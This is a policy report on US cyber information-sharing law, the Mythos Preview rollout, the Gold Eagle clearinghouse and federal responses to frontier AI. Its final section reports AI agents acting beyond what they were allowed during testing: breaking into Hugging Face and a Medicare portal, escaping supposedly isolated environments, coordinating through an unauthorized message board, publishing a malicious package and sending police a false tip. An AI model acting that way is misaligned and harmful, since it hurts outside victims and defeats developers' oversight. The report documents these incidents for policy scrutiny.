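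Developers have some lawful options. Each can delay its own model for its own reasons, because section 1 applies to agreements. They can jointly ask the government to impose a delay, since antitrust law generally protects such petitions. If the government then issued a valid order, they could obey it without having agreed among themselves. Officials could also ask each developer separately to wait.

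These options are harder to use when each developer will accept a delay of, say, a month only if its rivals do too, for fear of losing customers to them. An official could solve this problem by telling each company what the others had promised, but that could help create the kind of agreement that antitrust law forbids. Announcing only the government's own request would be legally safer but much less likely to work, because each company would have to guess how its rivals would respond.

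Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already offers one possible solution. It allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defense, and companies that follow an approved agreement have a defense against antitrust claims. The government has to consult antitrust officials, supervise meetings and find that it couldn't reasonably get the same result with a less anticompetitive arrangement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. It published the agreement in August 2020, five months after the President declared a national emergency.

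Five months would be far too slow for a dangerous model, but officials could write most of an agreement in advance, specifying what kind of test result would trigger a delay, how long the delay could last and who could end it. It is unclear whether section 708 would cover a joint delay, since the government has mainly used it to increase or organize supply. Still, it would be far better to ask the Justice Department about a draft agreement before an emergency than during one. The Department could also review a planned agreement and say whether it intended to challenge it, though that would not stop private lawsuits.

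### Two lapses and three extensions

Developers who rely on the 2015 law also need to know whether it is in force. Congress originally enacted it for ten years. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), its protections have since lapsed twice, once for six weeks and once for three days.

| Date | What happened | New expiry date |
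|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 | The law takes effect | 30 September 2025 |
| 1 October 2025 | The law lapses during a government shutdown | None |
| 12 November 2025 | A stopgap funding law revives it | 30 January 2026 |
| 31 January 2026 | The law lapses again | None |
| 3 February 2026 | Another funding law revives it | 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | A stopgap funding law extends it before it can lapse | 11 December 2026 |

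Congress renewed the law in February (Inside Privacy, 2026). The Senate then passed the latest stopgap, and the House approved it at the start of September, according to *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026). "CISA 2015" is a common nickname for the law and is easy to confuse with CISA, the agency. As of 23 November 2026, the protections were due to expire again on 11 December.

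Companies could keep sharing during the gaps, but the law did not protect what they newly shared. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* warned that the legal risk had increased, particularly for companies that shared information with one another. Companies still had some reassurance on antitrust, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had announced in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That statement, too, was about technical threat data and would not have helped with a joint delay.

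### Did legal uncertainty reduce sharing?

The Congressional Research Service wrote that without the law, some exchanges between companies, and even the market for cybersecurity services, "may collapse." But Daniel told Roll Call in October 2026 that he hadn't seen "too much change" in information sharing despite the lack of a long-term renewal.

Daniel's experience may understate the problem for AI developers. Members of the Cyber Threat Alliance had joined to share intelligence, so they were among the companies least likely to stop. Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations that were not yet sharing much. Many AI companies are in that position, and some of those at CISA's 2024 exercises were new to this kind of work.

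There is reasonable evidence that the law helped while it was in force. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (July 2025) concluded that policies and actions under it had "positively contributed" to sharing. But sharing through CISA's automated system had collapsed by 2022, when companies had full legal protection, so making sharing less risky is not enough if no one finds it worthwhile.

A newer report, GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), found that AI was making familiar attacks faster and larger. In one case from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into devices with weak security. For the report, GAO reviewed research and agency documents, interviewed people in government, industry and universities, and held a meeting of experts over several days.

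Several of GAO's experts said insufficient data sharing was a main difficulty for defenders. According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO also reported experts' concern that uncertainty over liability was a key reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools voluntarily. Their concern fits the gaps in the law's definitions, but it is expert opinion and does not show how many reports companies withheld.

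GAO also noted that there were no widely accepted criteria for judging the offensive or defensive abilities of generative AI. If two developers sent the government test results from different sets of networks, officials might be unable to tell which model was more dangerous. Better legal protection would lead developers to share more results, but it would not make those results comparable.

The GAO report offers policymakers 16 options, including better sharing of threat information and, according to Bureaucracy Times, long-term liability protection. It does not recommend a particular change to the 2015 law.

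### The fight over renewal

A long-term renewal has support in both parties. The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security Committee. He wants to amend the renewal to forbid federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call quoted him as saying he had been offering this amendment for more than two years.

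Paul is angry about CISA's efforts to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. That controversy had already made some researchers reluctant to work with the JCDC. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Paul of confusing the law with the agency. In 2025, Paul canceled a committee meeting where Peters had expected members to consider renewing the law. They discussed the speech provision several times without reaching an agreement.

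Peters has sponsored two bills that would extend the law through fiscal 2035. One would leave it otherwise unchanged, while the other would also have restored protection for information that companies shared during the first lapse. The House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved a third bill, from its Republican chairman, Andrew Garbarino, but the full House had not voted on it by October 2026.

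Supporters then turned to the annual defense authorization act, the same kind of bill that Congress used to create the JCDC's planning office. Section 1706 of the House version would extend the 2015 information-sharing law through 2035. According to Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*, the House passed the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The Senate had failed to open debate on its own version eight days earlier, by a vote of 50 to 46. MeriTalk reported that Democrats voted against opening debate, and that their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited military action involving Iran and the bill's overall cost. Those objections had little to do with the information-sharing law.

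On 1 November, 35 business associations from sectors including banking, energy, health care and telecommunications sent negotiators a letter asking them to keep section 1706 in the final bill. They argued that AI could now find and exploit software flaws at machine speed, so defenders needed to share information just as quickly. The associations represent companies that benefit from legal protection, but their argument about speed is good.

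Section 1706 would also define AI in the law, update the government's sharing procedures and address AI used strictly for cybersecurity. The government would have to maintain a way to share indicators in real time and be able to offer technical help to companies that use them. Defining AI might make it easier to report an attack on a model, but would not by itself make a model's test score an indicator. None of the changes MeriTalk described would allow rivals to agree on a delay.

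Congress has also passed a law that will require critical infrastructure companies to report certain cyber incidents and ransom payments to CISA. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. Even after the rule takes effect, an AI developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its model before anyone has misused it will probably have no incident to report.

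The politics of renewal may soon change. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat who co-sponsored Peters's bill to renew the law unchanged for ten years, is due to chair the committee in the new Congress, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). She has promised an early hearing on AI's risks to homeland security and infrastructure. Daniel wants Congress to renew the existing law for a medium term, then use that time to decide which new kinds of AI information companies should be able to share.

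## Claude Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing and Gold Eagle, April to July 2026

Congress was extending the 2015 information-sharing law a few months at a time when Anthropic announced, on 7 April 2026, that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic kept the model from the general public and gave it to selected companies so that they could repair their software first.

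Claude Mythos Preview was the first real case of a developer finding a sharp rise in a dangerous capability before general release. The case was close to a capability emergency, although Anthropic had weeks to prepare and no attacker was waiting. The JCDC had no visible part in the response. Anthropic decided which companies to warn, and in July the government opened a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, under the Treasury Department.

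### What the model could do

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company spent a few weeks running Claude Mythos Preview on widely used software. The model found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. Anthropic said the model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

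A developer's claims about its own product deserve some suspicion, but Anthropic offered ways to check these. It reported the three example flaws to the maintainers of the affected software, who fixed them before the announcement. For many other flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document without revealing the document's contents. When Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had written the document by April.

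The UK government's AI Security Institute also ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Some were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges. No model had completed any challenge at that level before April 2025.

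These challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion may require dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones." Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

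The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. No staff watched for intruders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The testers had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The AI Security Institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it was inside, but could not say how it would do against well-defended ones. The model also failed on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower," which imitates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching that equipment, so the failure is only weak evidence that it could not attack a power company's industrial systems.

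That reassurance lasted only until May, when the institute tested a newer version. It finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts at each, the difference between the two results could be due to chance, but no model had finished "Cooling Tower" before.

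The institute had estimated in February that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that pace. A second developer was therefore close behind within weeks, and restricting one company's model could give defenders only limited time.

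### How Anthropic chose who got access

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's program for giving defenders a head start. Its eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in their own products and in open-source software.

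Five of the eleven partners, counting Google, had been among the JCDC's nine original companies, and Cisco and Nvidia had attended its first AI exercise. The JCDC had already brought many of the right companies together, but Anthropic could reach them without it.

Anthropic also had more to offer these companies than CISA did. JCDC members often complained that they gave information and got little back. Glasswing partners got a model that nobody else could buy, and Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free usage. It gave another $4 million to open-source security groups, including $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers had repaired Log4j. In return, partners would share what they learned with one another "to the extent they're able." Anthropic would publish a report within 90 days.

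Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, reported that roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the company was adding about 150 organizations. Anthropic did not claim that partners had fixed all the flaws, and a company that finds flaws isn't much safer until it repairs them.

The selection of participants was the weakest part of the arrangement from the public's point of view. A private company decided who would get a defensive advantage, and it planned to charge participants for the model once their free credits ran out. Companies that specialize in protecting infrastructure did not appear to have a strong presence in the first rollout, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). Water and gas suppliers had some of the oldest equipment, and many could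 not simply install an update on a pump or a control panel.

A government body might have chosen a broader group, but it would probably have taken longer. Anthropic thought that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be better suited to run the work. In October, Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into a program with three levels of access, open to security professionals who qualify.

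### What the government knew, and when

Anthropic told the government about the model early. On 7 April it said it had been in "ongoing discussions" with US officials about what the model could do in attack and defense. An Anthropic official told Axios that the company had briefed CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was leading the administration's response, and the administration was reportedly holding calls with the heads of large technology and security companies.

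CISA had learned about the model but did not have access to it on 21 April, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was already using Mythos Preview and that Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly testing it. The Treasury was negotiating for access, and Cairncross was among the officials seeking it for more civilian agencies.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon made this harder. The company had refused to remove safeguards that stopped the military from using its AI for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. In February the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk, a designation previously used for foreign companies suspected of helping spies. A judge blocked the label in March, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic's Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, used Mythos despite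 the dispute. Several people declined to discuss Mythos with Axios because of the litigation.

It is less clear why CISA had to wait. Nick Andersen, its acting director, had told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like," but Axios could not establish whether the agency's troubles had delayed its access. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that the two companies each gave House committee staff a classified briefing on their cyber models late that month. CISA still had no access to the model at that point.

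CISA got full access to Mythos Preview in June, about two months after the announcement. Cairncross's office had still not set clear rules for using it, a US official said in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). By July, the agency's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which also stages mock attacks on federal agencies, was using Mythos to search federal code and had found a large number of flaws, according to Security Affairs' *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code*.

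According to published accounts, none of this work went through the JCDC. Axios described the April briefings and phone calls without mentioning it. JCDC members probably discussed Mythos in their private channels, but CISA staff could not test the model for two months, so they could add little to what Anthropic had already told members. Many of the largest members were Glasswing partners and knew more than CISA did.

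Easterly, who had left CISA by then, wrote that the agency "could play a critical coordinating role." Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that meetings with executives are mostly a waste of time unless staff follow up on them, turn them into policy and talk to the people who operate the equipment. The JCDC's contractors had done much of that kind of follow-up until their contract lapsed.

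### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement. He had called off a signing in May after technology executives reportedly objected to an earlier draft, and the final version was narrower, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). In the full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), section 2 mainly covers defending computer systems and section 3 covers the models that can attack them.

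Under section 2(d), the Treasury secretary had 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse," in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for flaws so that people don't all scan the same code. It would also find flaws itself, confirm that they are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. AI companies and infrastructure operators would take part voluntarily.

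Section 2(c) of the order could help some of the organizations that Glasswing had mostly missed. It directs CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cyber tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. But the order provides no new money, and CISA would have to do this with a much smaller staff.

Section 3(a) directs agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' advanced cyber abilities and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting CISA's director and several others. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate," so a developer could learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning exactly how the NSA had measured it. The tests would give officials the common criteria that GAO found missing, but outsiders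 couldn't check those criteria because the tests would be classified.

The tests cover only cyber abilities, so they leave out biological dangers, as the JCDC's founding law and CISA's playbook do.

Section 3(b) directs the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could use it in three ways:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model
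- let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, with protections for its secrets
- work with the government to choose the partners who get early access

The order's 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come months before any public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that gave officials two days would still comply with the order.

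Under the framework, the government would have tested Mythos Preview before Glasswing's partners did. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks by 7 April, so officials would have needed access by about February or early March. They could then have asked Anthropic to include CISA and some water utilities. But the Pentagon was trying to cut Anthropic off at that time, and the company would have been asked to give its most sensitive model to a Pentagon agency. A voluntary framework depends on good relations between the government and the developer, and those relations could easily be poor when an emergency begins.

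Under section 3(c), the agencies may not treat section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. They keep the powers that Congress gave them in other laws, so this is narrower than a ban on government interference. The order also has no instructions for what officials should do if their tests show that a model is too dangerous to release, though they could presumably ask the developer to wait.

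The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). In late July, National Law Review still described it as under development. It is unclear whether the agencies finished on time or whether any developer has used the framework. Developers can give officials early access without one, as the NSA's use of Mythos Preview in April shows. A finished framework would add a known procedure and agreed confidentiality terms.

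### How Gold Eagle handles a flaw

The White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days after the order's deadline for forming a clearinghouse, and said it was already receiving reports. Officials at first described its platform in several ways, but a CISA fact sheet made the arrangement clearer in August.

Gold Eagle depends on an existing website, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, or VINCE. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University runs VINCE and has helped researchers and software makers disclose flaws since 1988. CISA already used VINCE for its own disclosure program. Gold Eagle adds software that sorts AI-generated reports in bulk before they reach VINCE.

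Suppose a researcher uses an AI model to scan a free program for compressing files. The model produces 200 possible flaws, and one of them would let an attacker take over a water utility's computers. The report would probably go through these steps:

1. The researcher submits the batch to Gold Eagle. Anyone may report a flaw, and CISA asks people who find flaws by traditional methods to keep using VINCE directly.
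2. Gold Eagle's software removes duplicates and checks which flaws are real. Perhaps 30 of the 200 survive.
3. Reports that meet CISA's disclosure requirements open cases in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. The researcher, the program's volunteers and the coordinators can discuss each case there.
4. Officials and engineers rank the flaws. CISA and the CERT Coordination Center already share a method that sorts flaws by how urgently people need to act instead of giving each a score. The flaw that threatens the utility should rank near the top.
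5. Industry and government engineers help the volunteers write and test a patch.
6. The volunteers release the patch, and Gold Eagle tells software companies, federal agencies and infrastructure operators why it matters. CISA tries to have everyone disclose the flaw at the same time, so that attackers don't learn of it before users can protect themselves, as CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* explains.

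The utility then has to install the patch. Gold Eagle can't make the volunteers write the patch or make the utility install it.

Security experts mostly thought the last step would be the most useful. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Dan Lorenc, head of the software security firm Chainguard, called it "a really important role for the government" to tell people about a flaw and what to do about it. Officials may know which industries a foreign state is trying to sabotage, which could help software makers decide what to fix first. Speed matters because attackers can now use AI to write a working attack within minutes of learning about a flaw. The security firm Mandiant found in March that patches arrived an average of seven days after attacks.

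Lorenc saw less need for the second step, because companies had become much better at separating real flaws from AI's mistakes. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, doubted that Gold Eagle could coordinate scanning, since researchers around the world would keep scanning whatever they liked. She thought the government might at least stop its own agencies from duplicating each other's work.

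Moussouris also warned that the CERT Coordination Center had too few analysts for a program of this size. Cybersecurity Dive noted that without more money, reports could wait weeks or months, as the ransomware warning to CISA reportedly had.

### Who runs it, and what remains secret

The Treasury leads Gold Eagle under the executive order, and CISA and the Defense Department help manage it. The administration did not say at launch which agency would handle daily operations, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). In August, CISA said only that it was helping to run the clearinghouse.

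One reason to put the Treasury in charge is that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. But researchers and software makers have worked with CISA and the CERT Coordination Center for years, and Moussouris pointed out that the Treasury has neither those relationships nor a mission to coordinate the handling of flaws. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, wanted the government to rebuild CISA's staff instead of creating a new body.

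Carnegie Mellon's role should reassure companies somewhat. The university's Software Engineering Institute, which houses the CERT Coordination Center, is a federally funded research center that has to stay independent and generally can't compete with private firms. A software maker might therefore trust the institute with a flaw that it would hesitate to show a rival. But the Defense Department sponsors the institute, and the law limits what the institute can do for other agencies. National Law Review noted that how the Treasury assigns work to the institute could affect how Gold Eagle operates.

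The administration had not named Gold Eagle's members by mid-July. The White House mentioned only "open-source software partners" and infrastructure companies. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Anthropic had said it would take part. Officials planned to use Anthropic's Mythos to search for flaws. Without a list of members, outsiders can't tell whether other frontier developers have joined.

Companies also knew little about what would happen to their reports. At the launch, Gold Eagle's administrators were still building a way to distribute information about flaws without leaking it, a senior official said in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Moussouris worried that attackers would try to steal the whole collection of reports. A single break-in could expose unrepaired flaws in many companies' products, which makes the collection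 a far better target than any one company's files.

Companies' legal position was uncertain too. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that he saw little detail about protections for companies that report flaws voluntarily. That could discourage reporting most when a flaw has no fix yet. The senior official told The Record that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if the 2015 information-sharing law expired. Lawyers at Wiley suggested in Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* that contracts with participants could provide some protection if the law lapsed or did not fully apply.

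### Gold Eagle and the JCDC compared

| | JCDC | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | CISA | Treasury, with CISA and the Defense Department |
| Members | 321 partner organizations in May 2024 | Not named at launch; Anthropic has said it will take part |
| Subject | Planning for cyberattacks and responding to them | Finding, checking and fixing software flaws, especially ones that AI finds |
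| Powers over companies | None | None |
| Founding authority | A 2021 statute for CISA's planning office | A 2026 executive order, which a president can revoke |
| Legal cover for companies | The 2015 information-sharing law, for cyber threat indicators and defensive measures | The same law, perhaps with added contract terms |

The two bodies could complement each other. Gold Eagle is mainly a process for handling large numbers of reports, while the JCDC's main asset is people who know each other and can talk during an attack. If criminals began exploiting the flaw in the compression program, Gold Eagle could speed up the patch, but someone would still have to bring together the cloud companies, security firms and utilities under attack. Wiley's lawyers advise companies to report active incidents through the existing channels instead of Gold Eagle.

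Gold Eagle fixes one problem with CISA's AI playbook by giving a developer whose model finds thousands of flaws somewhere to send them in bulk. The developer would be reporting the flaws, however, and the model's ability to find more of them falls under the NSA's tests in section 3. In an emergency, the developer might have to work with the Treasury's clearinghouse and the NSA at the same time, while officials at each knew only part of what was happening.

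### Restrictions on individual developers

The government took its strongest actions that summer without going through a joint body. Later in June, the administration used export controls to restrict two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Defense One reported that the government had effectively banned both over a weekend, causing an uproar among security and AI specialists. Anthropic had to take the models offline.

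Administration officials cited security worries but relaxed the restriction within weeks, according to The Record. Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 for some US organizations with the government's approval. Notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page record the interruption and the end of the export controls.

Trump had signed an order disclaiming mandatory preclearance only weeks earlier. The restriction did not necessarily contradict the order's text, since section 3(c) doesn't limit other powers, but in practice Anthropic needed the government's approval before it could offer its model again. A developer deciding whether to show officials a worrying test result would have to consider that they might ban the model.

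The export controls show that the government can stop a release within days if it is willing to use its legal powers. Neither the JCDC nor Gold Eagle could do this. But the restriction also hurt defense, because the only organizations with access to Mythos 5 had been vetted, and some were using such models to find flaws in their own systems. A joint body might have helped officials work out, before they acted, who needed to keep the model and on what terms.

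The administration also asked OpenAI to limit a release. OpenAI had already chosen to release an earlier model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to different groups of users in stages. Such requests have no legal force, but the action against Anthropic gives developers a reason to take them seriously. Dealing with each company separately avoids much of the antitrust risk of a joint delay, but a restricted developer's rivals can keep releasing their own models. The White House did not announce the Super Intelligence Force, its task force on AI, until October.

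### What companies built for themselves

Companies also organized without waiting for the federal government. The industry-led Alliance for Critical Infrastructure was one response to a weaker CISA. Other efforts focused on open-source software. The Linux Foundation created Akrites with support from Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Chainguard created Athena with partners including Cisco and JPMorganChase, while IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell.

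Stamos thought these efforts made a federal clearinghouse unnecessary. He told Cybersecurity Dive that "the private sector is doing a great job here." That may be true of finding and repairing flaws, where companies have the engineers and the best models. His argument is less convincing for small utilities, which may not belong to any of these groups, and for threats that only an intelligence agency can see.

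With several programs available, the researcher who found the flaw in the compression program could report it to Gold Eagle, to one of the industry projects or directly to the volunteers who maintain the software. If two of these groups started work on the flaw without knowing about each other's efforts, they could waste time or publish at different times. Lorenc hoped the organizers would cooperate and expected them to end up with "some flowchart about who you tell in what order."

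## AI agents' break-ins and the Super Intelligence Force, June to December 2026

Lorenc's flowchart was meant for flaws in software, but in the same months AI developers also reported that their own AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems during training and testing. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorized actions, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* Its author, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, thinks the real number is probably above 80, and that about half the cases affected someone outside the developer.

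Mitiga sells protection against such incidents, so its co-founder has a reason to give a high count. But some of the developers' own researchers guessed much higher. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reported that many of them thought there could have been hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments over the summer.

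Most of these cases were too small to count as capability emergencies, but they are a good test of whether developers tell the right people quickly, which is the first thing any joint response needs.

### Four break-ins and how long notice took

The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. OpenAI's agents attacked the site in July during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In August, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

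An OpenAI agent had also entered the online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, in June. Anthropic's models breached three organizations in tests dating back to April, and one of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May.

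| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's three organizations | Gemini's three companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| When it happened | 11–13 July | 18 June | Tests dating back to April | May |
| When the developer knew | 20 July | Unclear | By 30 July | Unclear |
| When the victim knew | By 16 July | 10 September | Unclear | Unclear |
| When a government knew | Unclear, but the attack was public from 16 July | 10 September, since the victim was a government agency | Unclear, but public from 30 July | Unclear |
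| Known channel | Hugging Face's own disclosure | Notice from OpenAI to Australia | Anthropic's public disclosure | Google's confirmation |
| Known delay | 7 days from the end of the attack until OpenAI identified its agents | 84 days from access to notice | 3 to 4 months from the earliest tests to public disclosure | About 4 months until Google confirmed it |

The delays are not strictly comparable because each ends with a different event. For instance, Anthropic may have told the three organizations privately before it told the public, and Google may have known about Gemini's break-ins well before confirming them.

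The 84 days in the Medicare case could have two explanations. If OpenAI noticed the access in June but didn't tell Australia until September, the problem was its willingness to report. If it didn't notice until September, the problem was its monitoring, and a stricter rule about notifying victims would have made little difference.

In a smaller incident, on 18 July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic didn't detect the tip until 72 days later, about 28 September, and told the police in early October. Roughly nine-tenths of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the police criticized both the delay in detecting the tip and the delay in telling them.

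Late notice also makes it harder for the victim to find out what happened. Mitiga's co-founder points out that companies typically keep their access records for 90 days. After an 84-day delay, a victim with that policy would have had six days left before its records of the break-in were deleted, and after four months they would already have been gone. The developer would still have a record of what the agent tried to do, but the victim would have no independent way to check it.

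### Did anyone use the JCDC?

It is unclear whether the JCDC helped with any of the four incidents. TechRadar's and Johnson's accounts don't mention the JCDC or its AI playbook. In the known notices, OpenAI informed Australia directly, and the other organizations informed the public directly. This is weak evidence that the JCDC wasn't involved, since its channels are private.

The playbook was a poor fit in any case. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a set of slides prepared at NIST, associates the playbook's working definition of an incident with AI as the victim or target, but in the summer's cases the AI was the intruder. A victim could still have reported an ordinary break-in to CISA, as Mitiga's co-founder advises, but the developer would have had to adapt CISA's checklist.

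The JCDC could perhaps have been most useful in the Hugging Face case by passing information from Hugging Face to the frontier developers. Between 16 and 20 July, Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it, but OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. If Hugging Face had posted the attackers' network addresses in a channel that included the frontier developers, each developer could have checked them against its own test machines. OpenAI might then have recognized its agents a few days sooner. This would only have worked if Hugging Face had seen addresses that led back to OpenAI. But the check takes little effort, and a developer can run it without admitting anything to its rivals.

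### The White House accord

The White House first responded with a pledge. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed an agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House later listed as SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general.

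The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding" and the White House was considering whether to turn it into regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) lists four commitments. Each company would:

- set up strong internal controls to monitor what its AI can do
- create an internal team for this work
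- work with independent outside auditors
- form an independent committee to oversee the people who run the controls

None of these is a promise to tell a victim or the government about a break-in. The accord might still shorten delays indirectly, because an outside auditor asking how a company monitors its agents could have found the weakness that let the Philadelphia tip go unnoticed.

The companies had no deadlines until 3 December, when they met administration officials. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire an auditor, and announce a process for making sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." Models had accessed systems in this way over the summer. The companies also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January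 2027, and said they would "aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

Microsoft and Amazon, two of the JCDC's first members, were not among the signers. Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said in November that more companies could join.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Clayton in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) named three others who would help lead it: Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the secretaries of defense and the Treasury, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as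 members.

The Super Intelligence Force is a much more senior group than the JCDC. Its members could bring a decision about a dangerous model to the president within hours, while CISA's analysts would have to send it up through several layers of government. But cabinet members don't have time to compare server logs, so the force would depend on other agencies' staff to work out what had happened.

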